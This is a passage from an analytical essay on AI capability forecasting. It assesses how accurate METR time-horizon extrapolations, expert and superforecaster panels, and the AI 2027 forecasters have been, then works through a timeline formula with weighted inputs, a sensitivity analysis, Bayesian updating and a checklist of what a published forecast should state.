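|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's first two dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The last two rows are for a harder milestone, so the forecasts moved further than the dates alone suggest.

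Forecasters can revise often and still be using evidence well. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Moving a date later and then earlier meets this standard. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) argues that the November revision was predictable. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. On this view, forecasters had given too little weight to companies' statements about themselves. Discounting those statements was defensible, though, because the companies gain from appearing to be ahead and outsiders could not check the claims.

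Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that in 2025 the scenario read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the previous four years. This is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT. However, this assessment is one reader's judgement rather than a score, and that reader helped to write *AI 2027*. People also remember the scenarios that came true better than the many that did not.

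### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In a forecasting panel, many people answer the same question, which reduces the influence of any one person. The Forecasting Research Institute runs several panels that compare AI experts with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its 2022 tournament had 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

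The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On this question the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone can't establish that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. It does show that their general forecasting skill didn't make up for a poor sense of how fast AI was improving.

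The institute's newer panel, a three-year survey, asked about METR's chart between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6 hours for the end of December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours.

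The panel also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. These dates are hard to reconcile with the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean each doubling took about two and a half years. Perhaps few individual panellists believed this, because the medians on two questions can come from different people. Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores already puts OpenAI's newest model at about nine hours, though METR has not published a measurement that would confirm or refute this.

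The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a similar milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

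Events up to 2028 could provide strong evidence against the panel but only weak evidence against the forecasters. Suppose the panel gives such an AI a 2% chance of arriving in that period and the forecasters give it 50%. If it arrives, the result favours the forecasters by 25 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the panel by only about 2 to 1. So even if the forecasters are badly wrong, it could take years to show it. The panel answered before METR's report came out, so the two groups' forecasts may be closer in its next survey.

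The wording of a question can also make a panel's forecasts misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on an early survey because one question asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement, not how likely the event was. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, published a full account of the error. Another weakness is that answers to conditional questions can't be scored if the condition never occurs. In August 2025, for example, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI passed certain hypothetical tests.

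### Do the errors run one way?

When recent forecasts of test performance have been wrong, they have mostly predicted too little progress. Examples include the seven-month trend, Cotra's January forecast, the mathematics question, the 2026 panel and the plateau that one sigmoid model predicted for mid-2026. Of the two-step benchmark forecasts discussed earlier, one was too low and another somewhat too high.

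Reasoning models sped up progress from 2024, so anyone who relied on older data underestimated several measures at once. By the formula above, a handful of such correlated errors may provide little more evidence than one. People are also more likely to write about being surprised than about being roughly right. However, an older analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that its users had expected more progress than occurred.

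Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have more often been too high. *AI 2027* overestimated public concern and China's response, and OpenAI's agents do much less on real requests than their test horizons suggest. So although people keep underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks, that doesn't justify shortening every timeline.

### Trend lines or judgement

The errors below are in doublings, so −1 means that the forecast was half the outcome. For the end of 2026, the outcome is the provisional figure of 40 hours.

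| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* curve, 80% horizon at end of 2025 | 4 hours | at most 1.5 hours | at least +1.4 |
| 7-month trend, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | −1.9 |
| 4-month trend, February 2026 | 7.9 hours | 12 hours | −0.6 |
| Long-run trend, end of 2026 | 20 hours | 40 hours | −1.0 |
| Cotra's median, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 40 hours | −0.7 |
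| 4-month trend, end of 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 0 |

Extrapolating a constant four-month doubling time gave the most accurate forecast. Cotra used judgement to adjust the long-run trend upwards, which improved on that trend, but the adjustment was too small. The *AI 2027* curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, was also less accurate than the constant four-month trend.

This comparison favours the four-month doubling time, which depends on a choice of data that happened to work. In January 2026, a forecaster could have chosen a doubling time of seven months from the data since 2019, four from the data since 2023 or three from the data since 2024. Three months would have predicted 80 hours for the end of the year, one doubling too many. A fairer test would fix a rule in advance, such as always using models from the previous three years, and apply it at many past dates.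 Epoch AI's rolling comparison of growth curves came closest to this, and the recent, steeper line also predicted best there on most measures.

### What forecasters changed after missing

Cotra's main change was to question the unit of measurement, because people can usually split longer projects into parts. Ngo's scale ended at one year for much the same reason. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might divide much larger projects among them. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A METR colleague proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. A year of one person's work that a team could finish in two weeks would then count as a two-week task.

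The AI Futures Project now relies less on horizons and more on coding uplift and revenue, and has corrected errors in its forecasting model. An earlier version assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research, which made its predictions too early, and ignored the time needed to retrain an AI model before new algorithms can improve it. Kokotajlo now forecasts by comparing actual progress with the scenario and stretching the remaining dates to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He moved his August forecast one month earlier on this basis.

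The group's allowances for error have had mixed results. Lifland had added more than a year to the earlier model's date of December 2028 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate. He also added time to the new model's output, but less. By November, he was forecasting 2027 for a harder milestone. Halstead cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Widening the distribution is a more reliable way to allow for unknown errors than moving the date, because they can make a date too late as easily as too early.

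Since August, the group has also made all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This separates a technical question from a political one but makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow development and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the group can say that the condition wasn't met. To be able to score the forecasts despite a slowdown, the group would have to state beforehand which measures count as one and how many months each would add.

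## What does a complete forecast look like, worked through with numbers?

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will succeed at 80% of real tasks that take a skilled person several months. The measurements in this example are published, but the forecaster's weights for them are invented, and readers who disagree with a weight can change it and redo the calculation.

### The formula

Say that agents' time horizon on test tasks is *G* times as long as their horizon on real work. The real-work horizon reaches a threshold *T* only when the test horizon reaches *G* × *T*. If the test horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then

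date = start + *D* · [log₂(*T*/*H*₀) + log₂(*G*)]

The bracket counts doublings, and *D* converts them into months.

| Symbol | Quantity | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| start | release date of the model with horizon *H*₀ | no better model was out by then |
| *H*₀ | that model's horizon on test tasks | the tasks and their human times are sound at that length |
| *D* | doubling time | the past pace continues, so its drivers keep growing |
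| *T* | threshold | an AI that can do tasks this long can do the job in question |
| *G* | real-work gap | the gap stays the same size |

The forecast counts from the release date of the model behind *H*₀, not from the day of the forecast. Someone who used the horizon of a model released in April 2026 but counted from December would get a date eight months too late. *H*₀ and *T* also need the same success rate. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so using its 50% horizon with an 80% threshold would skip at least two doublings, or 7 to 14 months.

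A forecaster can also count the same difficulty twice, once in *T* and once in *G*. Lifland's ten-year threshold for *AI 2027* already allows for messy work, so a forecaster who uses it should set *G* to 1. In this example, *T* is in hours of real work, and only *G* allows for messiness.

### The simple case

With no gap and a threshold of one working month (167 hours), the formula's only other inputs are a starting horizon and a doubling time. Reaching 167 hours from a starting horizon of 16 hours takes a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

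| Starting horizon | Doublings | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, April 2026 | 3.4 | 12 months (April 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| 4 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 5.4 | 19 months (November 2027) | 38 months (June 2029) |
| Added by a 33-fold gap | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |

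The best models this autumn have a reported horizon of 40 hours. Naam relays a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours derived from Anthropic's capability index. Replacing the spring figure with the autumn one leaves the faster forecast at April 2027, because growth from 16 hours to 40 in five months is close to a 3.6-month doubling time. It brings the slower forecast forward by five months, because a seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at only 26 hours by September.

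A 33-fold gap roughly doubles the wait from the 80% horizon, which moves the forecast for month-long real tasks to June 2029 at the faster pace and May 2032 at the slower one.

### Twenty-seven dates

The forecaster doesn't know *D*, *T* or *G*, so each gets three values, weighted ¼, ½ and ¼ from lowest to highest.

The values for *D* are 3.6, 5 and 7 months. The lowest is the latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues, and the highest is METR's long-run trend. The middle value has some support from a different set of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to WeirdML problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8.

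The values for *T* are 167, 1,000 and 2,000 hours, or about a month, half a year and a year of work. The AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his own requirement for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

*G* is 1 if test results carry over fully, 33 if Naam's figure for OpenAI is right, and 10 in between.

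The forecast starts from the 80% horizon of 4 hours in April 2026, because Naam's gap also refers to 80% success. Combining three values for each of three inputs gives 27 dates.

| *T* and *G* | *D* = 3.6 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, no gap | Nov 2027 | Jul 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 167 hours, 10-fold gap | Nov 2028 | Dec 2029 | May 2031 |
| 167 hours, 33-fold gap | Jun 2029 | Aug 2030 | May 2032 |
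| 1,000 hours, no gap | Sep 2028 | Aug 2029 | Dec 2030 |
| 1,000 hours, 10-fold gap | Sep 2029 | Dec 2030 | Nov 2032 |
| 1,000 hours, 33-fold gap | Mar 2030 | Sep 2031 | Nov 2033 |
| 2,000 hours, no gap | Dec 2028 | Jan 2030 | Jul 2031 |
| 2,000 hours, 10-fold gap | Dec 2029 | May 2031 | Jun 2033 |
| 2,000 hours, 33-fold gap | Jun 2030 | Feb 2032 | Jun 2034 |

The probability of each date is the product of its three weights. The date in the centre of the table has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, and each corner combination, such as November 2027, has a probability of 1/64. To find the median, the forecaster puts the dates in order and adds up their probabilities until the total passes one half, which happens at December 2030. The total passes one tenth at November 2028 and nine tenths at November 2032, so the 80% range is four years wide.

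A more recent starting value would hardly change the median. Naam's extrapolation gives OpenAI's newest model an 80% horizon of about nine hours, which is also what 4 hours in April becomes by October with a five-month doubling time. Lowering the required success rate to 50% has a larger effect. Starting from the 50% horizon of 40 hours in September, with the same weights, moves the median to autumn 2029.

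### Which input moves the date most

With all three inputs at their middle values, the wait is 56 months. Across all 27 dates, the 80% range is 31 to 79 months. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the other two at their middle values, shows how much each contributes.

| Input | Wait at lowest and highest value | Difference | 80% range if the middle value were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 41 and 79 months | 38 months | 40 to 65 months |
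| *G* | 40 and 65 months | 25 months | 41 to 79 months |
| *T* | 44 and 61 months | 18 months | 40 to 79 months |

Uncertainty about the doubling time widens the range most. Knowing the doubling time exactly would cut the width from 48 months to 25, while knowing the gap or the threshold would cut it only to 38 or 39.

This order depends on how far away the target is. Changing the doubling time *D* from 3.6 to 7 months adds 3.4 months for every doubling still needed, whereas changing the gap *G* from 1 to 33 always adds five doublings, or 25 months at the middle pace. The two effects are equal when the target is 7.4 doublings away. Month-long tasks at 50% success are 5.4 doublings away, starting from 40 hours with a tenfold gap, so the change in the gap moves the date by 25 months and the change in the doubling time moves it by 18. A better estimate of the gap therefore helps more when forecasting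 next year's agents, but over the next decade the doubling time matters more.

The starting horizon, *H*₀, matters less than any of these, even though measurements of it differ widely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's 12. A threefold error in *H*₀ equals 1.6 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by eight months at the middle pace.

The inputs rank the same way in a real revision. When Kokotajlo lowered his threshold in April, he also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The best 80% horizon on record was then 1.5 hours. With *G* at 1, because his threshold is on METR's scale, the formula gives a wait of 66 months from that horizon under his old inputs. The faster doubling time shortens the wait by 18 months, and the lower threshold by another six. The formula's date is then autumn 2029, more than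 a year later than his published median of mid-2028. Most of the difference is presumably because doublings get shorter and AI speeds up research in his full model.

### A doubling time that changes

The formula assumes that the doubling time *D* stays constant. If growth is superexponential and each doubling takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before, *n* doublings take *D* · (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)/*r* instead of *D* · *n*. Over the 11.3 doublings needed in the central case, *r* has a large effect on the wait.

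| Doubling time, starting at 5 months | Central date |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% each time | March 2029 |
| Shrinks by 5% each time | December 2029 |
| Stays constant | December 2030 |
| Grows by 5% each time | May 2032 |
| Doubles to 10 months at the end of 2028 | January 2033 |

The last row is a simple version of the compute slowdown in OpenAI's spending projections. By the end of 2028 the horizon has doubled 6.4 times, and the remaining 4.9 doublings take 49 months instead of 24.

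*r* should have its own weights, like the other inputs, because the table covers almost four years. It also separates this illustration from the most aggressive published forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They don't define that milestone by a horizon, but if it requires real tasks of a month or more at 80% success, a constant doubling time reaches it in 2027 only with the fastest pace, the shortest threshold and no gap. With any other inputs in the table, reaching it in 2027 requires doubling times to shorten. Zvi warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates dramatically.

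### A gap that widens

The simplest way to allow for a widening gap is to use the real-work doubling time for *D* and leave *G* at its present size. If the doubling time is five months on tests and seven months in real work, the central wait rises from 56 months to 79.

The forecaster should then check what this implies about the gap. Over 79 months the test horizon would double 15.8 times and the real-work horizon 11.3 times, so a tenfold gap would grow to about 230-fold. Agents would succeed at test tasks that take one person more than a century, while just managing real work that takes half a year. That seems implausible to me, since companies would have strong reasons to train on the kinds of work where their agents kept failing. I find it easier to believe that the gap would widen for a year or two and then stabilise, which would add a fixed delay.

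### Inputs that move together

Multiplying the weights treats *D*, *T* and *G* as independent, which they probably aren't. A short doubling time should come with a large gap if horizons are growing fast because companies train heavily on tasks that a program can grade, but with a small gap if models are becoming more capable in general.

To see how much this matters, the forecaster can link the two inputs completely and leave *T* independent:

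- If fast growth always comes with a large gap, the 80% range is June 2029 to May 2031.
- If the inputs are independent, it is November 2028 to November 2032.
- If fast growth always comes with a small gap, it is September 2028 to November 2033.

The median is December 2030 in all three cases, but the width of the range varies from two years to more than five. A median alone doesn't show this difference. A forecaster who has no evidence about the link should at least publish the widest of the three ranges next to the main one.

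### Milestones that no horizon captures

Agents could reach the threshold and still lack the judgement, learning or cooperation that a job requires. Even the two top models on Epoch AI's index failed its test of office work, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

A forecaster can allow for this by adding a delay with some probability. If the forecaster assigns a one-in-three chance to such an obstacle adding two years, the median moves from December 2030 to May 2031, and the end of the 80% range moves from November 2032 to September 2033. The forecast should also include some probability that the trend stops altogether, because the formula always produces a date. A 10% chance of that barely changes the median, but it extends the range to June 2034, the last date in the table.

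The alternative is to measure the milestone more directly. OpenAI came close to doing this for the Automated Coder in the autumn, when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These are stated preferences from enthusiastic users, and they cover a researcher's team rather than a company's whole engineering staff. Still, repeating the survey every quarter would track progress towards the milestone without using task lengths.

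Speed-up measurements are another option, but they have become harder to make. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to join its randomised trial, or kept tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial probably understated the gain. It is also hard to measure how long each task took when developers run several agents at once.

### Updating on a new measurement

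In April 2027, a year after the starting point, the 80% horizon would be 40 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, 21 hours if it doubles every 5 months, and 13 hours if it doubles every 7 months.

Suppose METR then measures exactly 40 hours. This result favors the fastest doubling time, but the measurement is too noisy to rule out the others. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about one doubling. With an error of that size, a reading of 40 hours is 0.65 times as likely under a five-month doubling time as under the fastest one, and 0.27 times as likely under a seven-month one. The new weights are the original weights multiplied by these ratios and rescaled to add up to 100%.

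| Doubling time | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25% | 39% |
| 5 months | 50% | 50% |
| 7 months | 25% | 11% |

The median moves 11 months earlier, to January 2030. A reading on the fastest line therefore justifies a substantial revision, but not the jump to 2029 or earlier that some combinations in the table would give.

The calculation works only if the 40 hours and the original 4 hours come from comparable tasks. METR's older task collection is unreliable at these lengths, so METR would have to retest Mythos Preview on the newer tasks. The forecaster could then calculate growth from two results on the same collection.

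### What a published forecast should state

A reader should be able to reproduce a forecast when it appears and score it when it comes due. For that, the forecaster has to state:

- The data window. This means the models and tasks behind the doubling time, and the period they cover. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025 so far. Any one of these without its period would have been misleading.
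- The success rate. It should be the same for the starting horizon and the threshold, and the forecast should say whether a task counts as a success if a person stepped in to help.
- The threshold. A number of hours needs a reason why work of that length is enough for the milestone, and "a year" needs a note on whether it means 2,000 working hours or 8,760 hours on the clock.
- The gap. The forecaster should give its size, the success rate it refers to, and whether the threshold already allows for it.
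- The curve. A straight line needs a reason to expect no bend, and a bent one needs a published value for the bend and a range around it.
- The drivers. If the forecast relies on growing spending, it should say how long that growth can last. At list prices, OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day in October, up 105% in a month. Six more months at that pace would bring the figure to about $1.7 million a day.
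- The resolution rule. Someone has to decide whether the event happened, using a named source and a fallback, since METR skips some models and may publish long after a release. The rule also has to cover unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three at Anthropic that finished training between July and October 2026. A forecast about what exists could come true months before one about what customers can buy.
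- The update rule. The forecaster should write down in advance which results would move the date, and by roughly how much. Greenblatt explained that very fast progress in 2025 might have meant an eight-hour horizon at 50% by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, so readers could see why he revised his timeline.
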